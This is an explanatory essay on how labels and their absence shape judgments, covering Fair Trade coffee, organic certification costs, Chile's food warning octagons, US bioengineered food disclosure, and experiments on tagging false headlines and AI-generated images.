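Fair Trade coffee shows that producers can pay for a label and still sell most of their crop without it. The scheme aims to raise the incomes of small growers in poor countries. Buyers must pay the market price or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. In Central America the minimum was $1.21 a pound until June 2008 and $1.25 for some years after. Buyers also pay a "social premium" for community projects, which rose from 5 to 10 cents a pound in 2007.

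To take part, family farmers have to belong to a cooperative that meets standards for elections, transparent contracts and other matters. Since 2004, cooperatives have also had to pay for their annual inspections. A certified cooperative may sell its whole crop as Fair Trade if it can find buyers. The scheme does not limit how many cooperatives can join, and certifiers in the producing countries earn a fee for each certification, so they have no reason to discourage applicants.

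De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that these rules eliminate most of the benefit that coffee drinkers think they are paying for. A grower's expected gain from each certified pound is:

share sold as Fair Trade × (social premium + any gap between the minimum and market prices) − cost of certification

If cooperatives expect to gain from certification, more of them join. They compete for the same Fair Trade buyers, so each sells a smaller share of its crop under the label, until the expected gain is close to zero. With a premium of 10 cents and a certification cost of 3 cents, growers break even when they sell 30 per cent of their coffee as Fair Trade.

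The researchers tested this with the records of an association that buys coffee from about 100 Central American cooperatives and sells it abroad. The records cover 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 sales between 1997 and 2009. The association often sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and the rest as ordinary coffee. The researchers compared the two prices to measure how much the label added for the same beans, since Fair Trade coffee might otherwise sell for more because it is better.

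In the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, when the market price was near 60 cents a pound, coffee sold as Fair Trade earned about 60 cents more. All of the association's coffee was certified, but the share it sold as Fair Trade fell as low as 13 per cent during the crisis and never exceeded 28 per cent. The premium during the crisis therefore averaged only about 10 cents per certified pound.

Over the full 13 years, the gain before certification costs averaged 4.4 cents per certified pound. De Janvry and colleagues estimated that certification cost about 3 cents a pound, which growers had paid themselves since 2004. The net gain over the whole period was 2.5 cents a pound, but growers lost 1.2 cents a pound between 2005 and 2009, when market prices were mostly above the minimum. For a typical Guatemalan grower, the overall gain was worth between $20 and $50 a year. If the association had sold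 all its coffee as Fair Trade, its average price would have been $1.35 a pound instead of $1.15.

The share sold as Fair Trade fell when the label was worth most, which fits the theory. No grower would choose to sell less coffee under the label just as the premium rose, so de Janvry and colleagues conclude that too many others were trying to sell under it too. Roasters may also have bought less Fair Trade coffee when it cost twice as much as ordinary coffee, which would also have lowered the association's share. The researchers lacked the worldwide figures on certified coffee needed to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the association sold most of its coffee without the label, although the growers had met the standard.

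The evidence from Costa Rica is more favourable. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) followed every coffee mill in the country from 1999 to 2014. In interviews, cooperatives often said they had turned to Fair Trade because they were struggling to sell their coffee otherwise, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified mills would make the label look worse than it was. The researchers instead compared each mill with itself over time and looked at what happened when the market price fell below the Fair Trade minimum.

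In those periods, certified mills got higher prices and earned more revenue. Certification also made mills less likely to close. The researchers estimate that average Fair Trade activity raised farm owners' incomes in an area by 2.2 per cent and lowered those of intermediaries, who transport, store and sell the coffee, by 2.6 per cent. Since intermediaries earned about 40 per cent more than farm owners, this narrowed the gap between them. Unskilled workers, who are the poorest group and 61 per cent of the coffee workforce, had no measurable gain.

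The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dragusanu and colleagues estimate that certified mills sold only 11 per cent of their eligible coffee as Fair Trade, an even smaller share than in the association's records. Both papers also find that growers gain most when the market price collapses. Certification works somewhat like insurance against a crash, with the annual fee as the price of the policy. De Janvry and colleagues think growers kept paying during the years of losses because they expected certification to help in the next crisis.

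Stricter entry rules would leave more of the premium for each certified grower but would shut out others who are just as poor. De Janvry and colleagues cite an estimate that small producers able to meet the Fair Trade standard could grow about seven times as much coffee as the scheme sold.

### What the organic seal costs a small farm

Many organic growers in the United States never get the certificate, which is a more familiar form of exclusion. OEFFA's *Fees and Deadlines*, the price list of an Ohio certifier, sets the 2026 fee at $1,195 for farms with organic sales below $9,999. Some certifiers charge less. In California, CCOF's *Service-Oriented Certification at Competitive Prices* lists a cost for many small farms of about $750 for the first year and $375 to $575 a year after that.

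The 2022 farm census, in USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Table 51. Organic Agriculture*, counted 1,042 farms with organic sales between $5,000 and $9,999. Their organic sales averaged about $7,000, so the Ohio fee would take 17 per cent of that and the later California fees between 5 and 8 per cent. Farms with organic sales of $50,000 or more averaged about $990,000, so a fee ten times Ohio's would take little more than 1 per cent.

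Fees are only part of the burden. The Center for Environmental Farming Systems' *Evaluating Barriers to Organic Production in North and South Carolina* (2024) surveyed farmers, who complained about record-keeping as often as about the cost of getting certified or of annual inspections. Of the 33 who described their methods, 19 used some organic practices without certification. The sample was small and not representative, but larger surveys have found similar results.

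*To certify or not to certify* (Veldstra, Alexander and Marshall, 2014) found that many American fruit and vegetable growers use organic practices but choose not to certify. According to FoodNavigator's *Organic production* (2014), 45 per cent of the 1,016 growers who gave usable answers used only conventional practices, 19 per cent mixed conventional and organic practices, and 36 per cent used only organic ones. Of those who used any organic practices, 71 per cent did not certify. So nearly half of the uncertified growers surveyed said they farmed organically at least in part, and a buyer who took a missing seal as proof of conventional farming would often have been wrong.

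The survey counted anyone who used some organic practices, and nobody inspected the farms, so some of the 71 per cent without a seal may not qualify for one. For example, a grower who skips weedkiller but uses synthetic fertiliser would fail the organic standard.

A study by Ariana Torres and Maria Marshall is more relevant to the question because it includes farms that had once passed organic certification. Of 234 currently or formerly certified farms, 36 per cent had dropped out, according to Purdue University's *Farmers drop organic labels over certification process, access to markets, study says* (2018). Small farms dropped out more often than large ones. Of the farmers who left, 72 per cent said they still used organic practices. Farmers who saw the paperwork, the cost or dealings with the certifier as barriers were more likely to leave.

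Many of these growers may have lost little by leaving. Veldstra and colleagues found that growers who use organic practices and sell directly to the public are less likely to certify, perhaps because their customers know them and can ask how they farm. Marshall thought that farms selling close to home were probably also more likely to drop the seal, whereas supermarkets require it. The seal therefore matters most when a farm sells to strangers, and a small organic farm without it may do well at a Saturday market but still be unable to sell through a shop.

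Some farmers also decline certification on principle. One farmer in the Carolinas thought the seal's standard was too loose, objecting that hydroponic growing was "just adding chemicals to water".

The response to fraud may have added to the burden. Shannon Ratcliff, who co-owns a certified farm in Watkins Glen, New York, blames the Iowa grain case for the recent decline in organic farming, saying it brought farmers more work and more inspection, according to an Associated Press story on TribLive. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of certified farms fell by 4 per cent nationally but by nearly 24 per cent in New York, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to USDA. The federal rules are the same in every state, so tighter checks alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

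### Making the label easier to get

The US government's main remedy is to refund part of the fee. Farms can currently reclaim 75 per cent of their certification costs, up to $750 for each category, such as crops or livestock (USDA Farm Service Agency, *USDA Helps Organic Producers with Certification Costs*, 2026). OEFFA calculates that this cuts its lowest fee to $400. In fiscal 2023 the programme paid more than $7.4 million to 10,522 farms and businesses, or about $700 each, according to another U.S. Senate letter (2026).

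The refund doesn't reduce the paperwork, and farmers have to pay the full fee first. They also can't predict when the money will come. Congress funded the programme in July 2025, but USDA took about a year to release that year's refunds, according to the National Organic Coalition's *Persistence Is Powerful*. The $750 limit is the same as when the programme began 20 years ago, according to MOFGA's *Federal Organic Cost Share Rebate Update*. Farm groups want it raised to $1,500.

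Refunds are the safest remedy for keeping the checks reliable, because they make inspection cheaper for the farm without making it less strict. But the farmer still picks the certifier, so the main conflict of interest remains. The government already covers much of the cost for small farms, so it could pay the certifier directly and choose which one to send, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

European governments pay farmers to farm organically. The Soil Association, a British organic charity, told FoodNavigator in 2014 that few European farmers farmed fully organically without getting certified, because the subsidies were likely to cover the cost of certification. It also said that British farmers received the lowest payments in Europe and that certification could still be too expensive for small farms there.

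A US farm with organic sales of no more than $5,000 a year may call its produce organic without a certificate if it follows the rules on growing, labelling and records, but it may not use the USDA seal. In 2022, 2,315 farms were exempt, down from 3,065 in 2017.

The exemption removes the annual inspection, so buyers have to rely on the farmer's word. But there is little room for large-scale fraud, because all farms with organic sales below $5,000 together sold about $6 million worth in 2022, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the national total. The limit also gives farms a reason to stay small or leave some sales off the books, since a farm that goes from $4,900 to $5,100 in sales may owe a $1,195 fee.

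Group certification lets many small producers share one certificate. In a 2011 census of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives, de Janvry and colleagues found that 35 per cent belonged to an association that held Fair Trade certification on their behalf. In organic farming, a group usually employs its own inspectors to visit every member. The outside certifier checks how well those inspectors work and visits only a sample of the farms.

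The US organic rules set the minimum sample at 1.4 times the square root of the number of members, or 2 per cent of members, whichever is greater. A group of 400 farms therefore needs at least 28 outside visits instead of 400. If ten members were cheating, a certifier that picked farms at random would have about an even chance of visiting at least one of them. The certifier must also visit every farm it considers high-risk, which improves the odds if it judges the risks well.

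The group's own inspectors therefore do most of the checking. They visit more farms than an outsider could afford to, and they know the local land and what it can grow. However, they work for an organisation that could lose its certificate if they report too many problems. Members have a similar conflict. One cheat can endanger everyone's sales, which gives the others a reason to stop the cheating but also a reason to hide it from the certifier.

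Certified Naturally Grown, a peer-run label that American farmers started as an alternative to the USDA organic seal, uses other growers instead of an outside certifier for its annual inspections. This keeps fees low, and a neighbouring grower may notice what a visitor would miss, such as a tomato crop that looks too good for a farm claiming to use no synthetic fertiliser. But growers may be reluctant to fail a friend, or too eager to fail a competitor. The label is also of limited use to farms that want to sell to supermarkets requiring organic certification.

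The history of small coffee farms suggests that a missing label is good evidence against a producer only when honest producers could easily have got the label and had a reason to use it. Otherwise, buyers who distrust unlabelled goods will penalise many honest producers. The same could happen to photographers whose cameras cannot sign their pictures and to writers whose work carries no "human-made" mark.

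## Compulsory food labels: Chile's warnings and US bioengineered disclosure

Food companies carry negative labels mainly because the law requires them to, unlike the organic seal, which small growers may want but cannot afford. Since June 2016, Chile has required black octagons on packaged food that is high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Since January 2022, the United States has required a notice on food made with genetic engineering, regardless of its effect on health.

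### Chile's octagons

Each octagon names one thing the food is "high in", so a packet can carry up to four. The law covers only food with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. It also bans marked products from schools and restricts advertising them to children. The limits became stricter in three stages, as Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) describe in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*:

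| Limit per 100 g of solid food | First stage, 2016 | Final stage, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 kcal | 275 kcal |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 400 mg |

Small producers had three extra years to comply, and the very smallest had until June 2026. The delay spared them some expense, but in the meantime a jar of jam might have lacked an octagon because it had less sugar or only because its maker was small.

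Companies have a reason to push for looser limits for a negative label, so that fewer of their products must carry it. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, knew of no company influence on Chile's limits. Legislators set them at nutrient levels that about 90 per cent of unprocessed foods do not exceed.

### When a warning is news

Barahona, Otero and Otero studied the breakfast cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile between May 2015 and March 2018. After the law took effect, sales of marked cereals fell by 26.4 per cent relative to unmarked ones and stayed down. Sales of marked cereals fell by less than that in absolute terms, because the relative figure also reflects the sales that unmarked cereals gained when shoppers switched to them.

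The researchers also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal, to find out which cereals people had misjudged. The sugar estimates were fairly accurate, but the calorie estimates bore little relation to the actual values. Sales of cereals with warning labels fell by about 40 per cent and did not recover if people had believed the cereals were low in calories. If people had already thought they were high in calories, sales dipped at first but recovered within six months.

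Barahona, Otero and colleagues later extended the analysis to other foods in *Food Labeling Policies* (2025). People in the survey knew almost exactly which soft drinks were sugary, and the octagons shifted soft-drink sales by only about 10 per cent. *Are Nutritional Warning Labels Effective at Steering Consumers Away from Unhealthful Foods?* (INFORMS, 2022) summarises an earlier study that found no such effect for chocolate and cookies, which few people think of as health food. Other explanations are possible. For example, cereals range from plain to very sweet, while most soft drinks are either fully sugared or diet, so a cereal buyer can more easily find something similar without an octagon.

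Shoppers compared products within a category but did not move between categories. Cereal accounted for 9.9 per cent of breakfast spending both before and after the law, so people did not give it up for eggs or fruit. The label could hardly help anyone choose within categories where nearly every product had a warning octagon or nearly none did, and these categories made up 59 per cent of food spending. Even so, Walmart customers bought 9 per cent less sugar and 6 per cent fewer calories per dollar spent.

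Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed the food purchases of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019. They projected the trend from the three years before the law and compared it with actual purchases during the law's second stage. They sorted products by the final limits throughout.

| Change from the projected trend | Products above the limits | Other products | All products |
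|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | −36.8% | +35.4% | −20.2% |
| Calories | −23.0% | +7.1% | −8.3% |
| Sodium | −21.9% | +7.3% (could be chance) | −13.8% |
| Saturated fat | −15.7% | +11.8% | −9.6% |

Extra calories from other products offset nearly a third of the calories that people cut from products above the limits. Some of that increase came from companies changing their recipes rather than people changing their habits. When a company reduces a yogurt's sugar to just below the limit, the remaining sugar is counted under "other products".

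These figures measure the effect of the whole law, including the school ban and a daytime ban on television advertising that began with the second stage. Some of the results also changed when Taillie and colleagues based their projection on a shorter period. The Walmart comparison of marked and unmarked cereals is better evidence of the octagons' effect, though the advertising rules also applied only to marked products.

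### Recipes that stop at the limit

Companies could avoid an octagon by changing the recipe. Of the 55 cereals above the first calorie limit in 2016, 13 were no longer above it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also moved below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Refrigerators cluster at the Energy Star limit in the same way, but Chile's cereals also clearly improved. Weighted by their sales before the law, they had 11.5 per cent less sugar in 2018 than in 2016.

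How much sugar companies removed depended on what it does in the food. Nearly all yogurts above the sugar limit moved below it, because sweeteners can replace sugar cheaply without much change in taste. Fewer than 10 per cent of cookies did, because sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and the cookie may crumble without it. Coca-Cola changed regular Fanta and Sprite in September 2017 to remove their sugar octagons. When the limits tightened, the clusters moved down to the new limits, but mostly in foods that were cheap to change. Rebolledo and colleagues report that the share of best-selling products above the final limits fell from 70.8 per cent in 2015–16 to 52.5 per cent in 2020.

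Shoppers may have gained almost as much from new recipes as from making better choices. Barahona and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model of the cereal market, that shoppers' gains were 70 per cent larger than they would have been if companies had changed neither recipes nor prices. In the model, the best limit is stricter than the one that gives shoppers the most information, because a stricter limit pushes companies to cut more sugar.

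Companies could also replace sugar with sweeteners, which did not require an octagonal warning. After the law, sugar in Chilean soft drinks and juices fell while the use of sweeteners rose, according to *Did the sweetness of beverages change* (Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues, 2022). The health effects of sweeteners are less certain than the harm from too much sugar. Mexico, Colombia and Argentina nevertheless require warnings about sweeteners, according to *The widespread presence of non-nutritive sweeteners challenges adherence to beverage guidance*.

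### What a packet without an octagon suggests

A shopper who sees no sugar octagon can usually infer that the food is below the limit, but not by how much. Under the first limit, cereals with 5 and 22 grams of sugar per 100 grams both went without the octagon, while one with 23 grams carried it. Barahona and colleagues interviewed Chileans who did not realise that companies might be aiming for the limit. A missing octagon also doesn't always mean that a food is below the limit. Plain oats have more than 350 calories per 100 grams but carry no octagon, because nobody has added sugar, salt or fat to them.

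So unmarked food could seem healthier than it is, much like the implied truth effect with untagged news stories. To test this directly, researchers would show people the same unmarked packet twice, once among marked packets and once among packets from before the law. The closest evidence comes from *Front-of-package ultraprocessed warning labels* (D'Angelo Campos, Taillie and colleagues, 2026), a trial with a different purpose. In it, 3,519 Chilean parents saw three invented packets of sour cream and onion crisps, with zero, one and two octagons. For half of the parents, every packet also had a white octagon with the word "ultraprocessed".

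The extra label lowered the parents' health rating by 0.33 points on a five-point scale for the unmarked crisps, but by only 0.11 for the crisps with two warnings. It also made parents 12 percentage points more likely to recognise the unmarked crisps as ultraprocessed, but made no clear difference for the crisps with two warnings. We would expect these results if parents had been judging the unmarked crisps too favourably.

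Two other explanations are possible, however. Parents may already have rated the crisps with two warnings so low that a third could hardly lower the rating further. Or they may simply have counted octagons, in which case any added label would have hurt the unmarked packet most. The trial therefore shows that a missing warning can hide something people care about, but not that the octagons on other packets improved the unmarked one's image.

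The opposite problem arises when warnings are so common that shoppers ignore them. Correa, Fierro and colleagues (2022), in *Why Don't You [Government] Help Us Make Healthier Foods More Affordable*, held focus groups with 69 mothers in Santiago in January 2021. Many said they had stopped paying attention because everything seemed to have a label. They also said they had learned from the octagons that some cereals and snack bars they had trusted were unhealthy. Poorer mothers complained that food without octagons cost more, so a clearer warning did not always change what they bought.

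### The American notice

Congress required disclosure of bioengineered food in a 2016 law, and USDA wrote the rule for it in 2018. A company could print a sentence such as "contains a bioengineered food ingredient", a round green symbol, a code for shoppers to scan, or a number for them to text. Anyone who looks at the packet can see the information in the first two forms. The other two require a phone, a signal and enough curiosity to use them in a shop, so a company could comply while few of its customers ever saw the information.

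The exemptions are broad. Restaurants and very small manufacturers do not have to give notice, and milk and meat do not require it just because the animal ate engineered feed. An ingredient may also contain up to 5 per cent engineered material without notice if the material got in by accident. The most disputed exemption was for highly refined foods, such as sugar from engineered beets, in which tests can no longer detect modified genetic material.

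A group of retailers and consumer advocates sued over the rule in 2020. The district court upheld most of it and faulted only the text-message option, which it left in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*. On 31 October 2025, a federal appeals court held that USDA had been wrong to treat food as free of modified genetic material just because tests could not detect any. It also ruled that neither the scannable code nor the text message was enough notice on its own. But it let USDA keep the word "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO", as Law360's *Natural Grocers, et al v. Brooke Rollins, et al* reports.

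Eichenberger, of the National Agricultural Law Center, expects the ruling to extend the notice to highly refined foods, but USDA may be able to restore part of the exemption. According to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025), the court noted that USDA can also set a minimum amount of engineered material and could base it on what tests can detect.

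After the ruling, the old rule was to stay in force until the district court issued its orders and USDA wrote new rules, as Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) explains. A timetable for those rules began to emerge in 2026, according to Mondaq's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*.

Extending the notice to refined foods would make it harder to check. Sugar from engineered beets is the same substance as sugar from ordinary ones, so inspectors would have to rely on records to tell which beets a factory used, as they do with organic grain. In Chile, by contrast, anyone can buy a packet of food and have a laboratory measure its sugar.

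### Vermont's 27 days

Opponents of the American notice had long argued that shoppers would take it as a sign of danger. Supporters replied that it would make people less afraid by giving them a sense of control. Researchers could test these claims in Vermont, where a state labelling law took effect in July 2016, though the federal law replaced it after 27 days.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared Vermont and national surveys from before and after Vermont's labelling law, using more than 7,800 responses collected between 2014 and 2017. Opposition to genetically engineered food rose nationally but fell in Vermont, where the researchers estimate that the labels reduced it by 19 per cent.

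The comparison has weaknesses. The Vermont survey asked how strongly people opposed genetically engineered food, while the national one asked how concerned they were about it, as Purdue University's *Ag economists* notes. Because Vermont was the only state tested, anything else that changed opinion there in those years would look like an effect of the labels. For example, people may have worried less once the long political fight over the law ended. Several large food companies also put the notice on packets nationwide to avoid making separate ones for Vermont, so people in the comparison group saw some labels too.

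The study is good evidence against the prediction that labels would cause widespread alarm. But it measured attitudes to genetic engineering, not purchases of labelled products. A shopper might become less opposed to the technology and still choose the soup without the label.

### "Non-GMO" salt

Companies can also advertise that their food involves no genetic engineering. The best-known mark for this is the butterfly of the Non-GMO Project, a non-profit organisation. It first appeared on packets in 2010 and has since spread to tens of thousands of products. The project's standard also covers refined ingredients and animal feed, so food can go without the federal notice and still not qualify for the butterfly:

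| Food | Federal notice under the 2018 rule | Butterfly |
|---|---|---|
| Tinned engineered sweetcorn | Required | Not allowed |
| Sugar from engineered beets | Not required if tests detect no modified genetic material | Not allowed |
| Milk from cows that ate engineered maize | Not required | Not allowed |
| Table salt | Not required | Allowed |

Congress anticipated part of this confusion, and the 2016 law bars companies from calling food "non-GMO" solely because it doesn't require a bioengineered disclosure. Shoppers can still assume that food without a disclosure is non-GMO, which would be wrong for the sugar and the milk.

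Some brands of salt carry a "non-GMO" mark, although salt has no genes to engineer. Some brands of orange juice carry one too, although shops sell no juice from engineered oranges. The claim is true of every salt, so it gives shoppers no reason to prefer one to another. A shopper who doesn't know this may distrust unmarked salt, and its maker may then have to pay for a mark to win that customer back.

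Defenders of such marks can argue that processed foods often contain additives made from maize or soya, so a product that seems free of genetically engineered ingredients may not be. That argument is reasonable for a flavoured drink, but not for pure salt.

### Harm and method

Chile's octagons are based on a quantity that anyone can measure and that does more harm the more of it people eat, so shoppers are right to read them as warnings. The American notice is about how the food was made. Under the law behind it, engineered food that has passed federal review must not be treated as less safe than other food solely because it is engineered, so a shopper who reads the notice as a health warning has misunderstood it.

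People sometimes confuse the two kinds of label. The mothers in Santiago took the octagons as a sign of processing, although the law sets no limit on processing. The proposed "ultraprocessed" label would combine the two kinds on purpose, since it describes a method that its supporters consider harmful in itself. A notice that a picture is "AI-generated" is closer to the American label, because it describes how the picture was made, not whether it will mislead viewers.

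Chile's experience suggests that a compulsory warning works best when it tells people something they did not know about a measurable harm. A label about how a food was made leaves people to decide whether the method is harmful. Companies can then profit from their suspicion by advertising products as free of something they never contained.

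## Warning tags, AI labels and trust in what is unlabelled

Nobody has directly tested whether Chile's octagonal warning labels make unlabelled food look healthier, but psychologists have run an equivalent test with news headlines. They showed one group a set of headlines without warnings and another group the same set with warnings on some of the false ones. Then they compared how the two groups judged the headlines without warnings.

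### Tags on false headlines

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began tagging some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this tag on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 from fabricated stories. One group saw no tags, while the other saw the tag on six of the false headlines.

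On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning tag lowered belief in a false headline by 0.032. Belief in headlines without a tag rose by 0.011, about equally for false and true ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. The tag worked better on headlines that suited the reader's politics, so people weren't simply rejecting warnings about their own side.

A second experiment, in February 2019, had 1,568 social media users say which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. Half of the headlines were false. One group saw no stamps. The other two groups saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and one of them also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

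| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

People became more willing to share unstamped false headlines when the only stamp in use was "FALSE". Pennycook and colleagues attribute this implied truth effect to ambiguity, since a headline without a stamp may have passed a check or never had one. Among people who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38 per cent said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed. When true headlines were stamped too, only 16 per cent thought so, and the effect disappeared.

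However, the "TRUE" stamp made people less willing to share true headlines that lacked it than when no headline had a stamp. This is the same exclusion problem that small farms face without an organic seal. Fact-checkers would also have far more work if they had to stamp true stories as well as false ones.

### How much an untagged headline should gain

Some extra trust in untagged headlines is reasonable. Let p be the share of headlines that are true and c the share of false headlines that get a tag. If the taggers never tag a true headline, then:

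P(true | no tag) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

In the first experiment, half of the headlines were true, and half of the false ones had a tag. Of the 18 untagged headlines, 12 were true, so a reader who knew only these numbers should have raised their estimate of the chance that an untagged headline was true from 50 to 67 per cent. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" stamp were true, or 80 per cent. When both stamps were in use, four true and four false headlines had neither, so the chance that an unstamped headline was true was again 50 per cent, and no implied truth effect should remain.

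If we read the accuracy scale as a rough probability, belief in untagged headlines rose by only about one percentage point in the first experiment, when a rise of 17 would have been justified. Readers did not know the numbers and had their own opinions about each story, but on average they were not too trusting of untagged headlines. Untagged false headlines still gained some belief, because readers could not tell them from the true ones.

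The justified rise may be much smaller in a real news feed. Suppose that 5 per cent of stories are false and fact-checkers tag a tenth of those. The share of true stories among the untagged rises only from 95 to 95.5 per cent. A one-point rise in belief would be about twice the justified rise.

### Twelve Instagram posts

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about pictures, that labels on some media might create an "implied un-manipulated effect" for the rest. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users.

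Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six showed news photographs of real events. The other six showed AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that people had shared online before fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA exposed them. One showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. The posts had no like counts, and the researchers blurred the account names so that people would judge only the picture and its short text.

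One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-generated", and a third saw "Misleading", with a line explaining that the post contained AI media. In both label groups, the label appeared on three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person. Under every post, the researchers asked whether the pictured event had taken place. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

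| Image | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled images | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled authentic images | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The two labels worked equally well, although one described only how the picture was made and the other warned of deception. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any such label as a general call for caution without thinking about its wording.

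The gain for unlabelled images was about a fifth of the loss for labelled ones. The gain was clear for unlabelled authentic images, but for unlabelled AI images it was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between these two gains could also be due to chance, and the study was too small to show whether unlabelled AI images gained less than authentic ones, or gained at all.

The participants were 31 years old on average, and only about 2 per cent were 55 or older. They also rated their internet skills highly. Older or less experienced users may respond differently to labels and to their absence.

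*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from a larger study of two experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. Their analysis suggests that two opposite reactions cancelled out. People who had seen labelled images took a missing label as a sign that a person had made the picture, but the labels had also made them more suspicious of pictures in general.

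We therefore have fairly good evidence that partial labelling raises trust in unlabelled images as a whole. The evidence that it raises trust in unlabelled fakes is weaker, because neither study that looked at them separately found a clear increase.

### Break-even coverage

If unlabelled fakes do gain, a platform that labels very few fakes could increase belief in fakes overall. Let d be the fall in belief for a labelled fake, s the rise for an unlabelled one, and c the share of fakes that carry a label. The average change in belief across all fakes is:

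(1 − c) × s − c × d

Setting this to zero gives the break-even coverage:

c = s ÷ (s + d)

The break-even point is about 17 per cent with d = 0.091 and s = 0.019, the overall gain for unlabelled images. It falls to about 11 per cent with s = 0.011, the estimate for unlabelled AI images alone. If a platform labels 10 of every 100 fakes, belief in those ten falls by a total of 0.91 points. If belief in each of the other 90 rises by 0.019, the total gain is 1.71 points, so average belief across all 100 fakes rises by 0.008.

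These figures are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which puts the break-even point between 6 and 25 per cent. The break-even point also depends on d. In an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, the label "AI-generated" had about half as large an effect. If d were halved and s stayed at 0.019, the break-even point would rise from 17 to 29 per cent.

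Pennycook and colleagues warn that tags will do net harm if fact-checkers reach fewer than a third of false headlines. The break-even share is 26 per cent for belief in their first experiment and 32 per cent for sharing in their second. In the second experiment, sharing of false headlines fell by 13.7 percentage points with a stamp and rose by 6.4 without one.

The most important assumption is that s stays the same whatever the coverage. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured s with half of the AI images labelled, a coverage far above the break-even points calculated from it. If a platform labels only a few fakes, people can infer very little from a missing label, so they may respond less to it. The last column of the table below is calculated with s rising in proportion to coverage and reaching 0.019 at 50 per cent.

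| Share of fakes labelled | Average change if s is always 0.019 | If s is always 0.011 | If s rises with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.008 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| 20% | −0.003 | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| 33% | −0.017 | −0.023 | −0.022 |
| 50% | −0.036 | −0.040 | −0.036 |

In the last column, labels reduce average belief in fakes at every level of coverage, so there is no break-even point. But this result requires people to know roughly what the level of coverage is, and most don't. If they hear that the law requires labels on deepfakes, they may assume that nearly all deepfakes have one. Belief in unlabelled fakes could then rise by more than 0.019 even when coverage is low. An experiment that showed different groups different levels of coverage would help to settle this.

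The formula also treats all fakes alike, but some reach millions of people and others almost nobody, so c should be the share of views rather than the share of images. Labels may also miss the worst fakes, since people who use AI to deceive are the least likely to disclose it. If most labels go to pictures that wouldn't have deceived anyone, overall coverage may be high while coverage of harmful fakes stays below the break-even point.

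If half of users never notice labels, d and s both fall by half, so the break-even point stays the same.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that four large platforms had labelled 33 per cent of the deepfakes in a sample of posts on high-risk topics. That is above both break-even points for AI images, though only just above the one for sharing false headlines.

### Does extra trust in unlabelled images do harm?

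A gain of 0.019 in trust is small, and much of it may go to authentic images. Many people mistake real news photographs for synthetic ones, so a little more trust in real pictures can correct that error. People can also misjudge faces. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, cite a study in which people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than they did real human faces.

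Partial labelling should also help people tell authentic images from fakes. Suppose that all unlabelled images gain s, whether authentic or not. Authentic images then gain s on average, while fakes change by (1 − c) × s − c × d. The gap in belief between the two widens by:

c × (s + d)

Labelling widens the gap between belief in real and fake content at any level of coverage. If a platform labels 10 per cent of fakes, the gap grows by 0.011, even though average belief in fakes also rises by 0.008. Whether such a label does more good than harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The damage from believing one forged picture of an attack might outweigh the benefit of slightly greater trust in a hundred real photographs.

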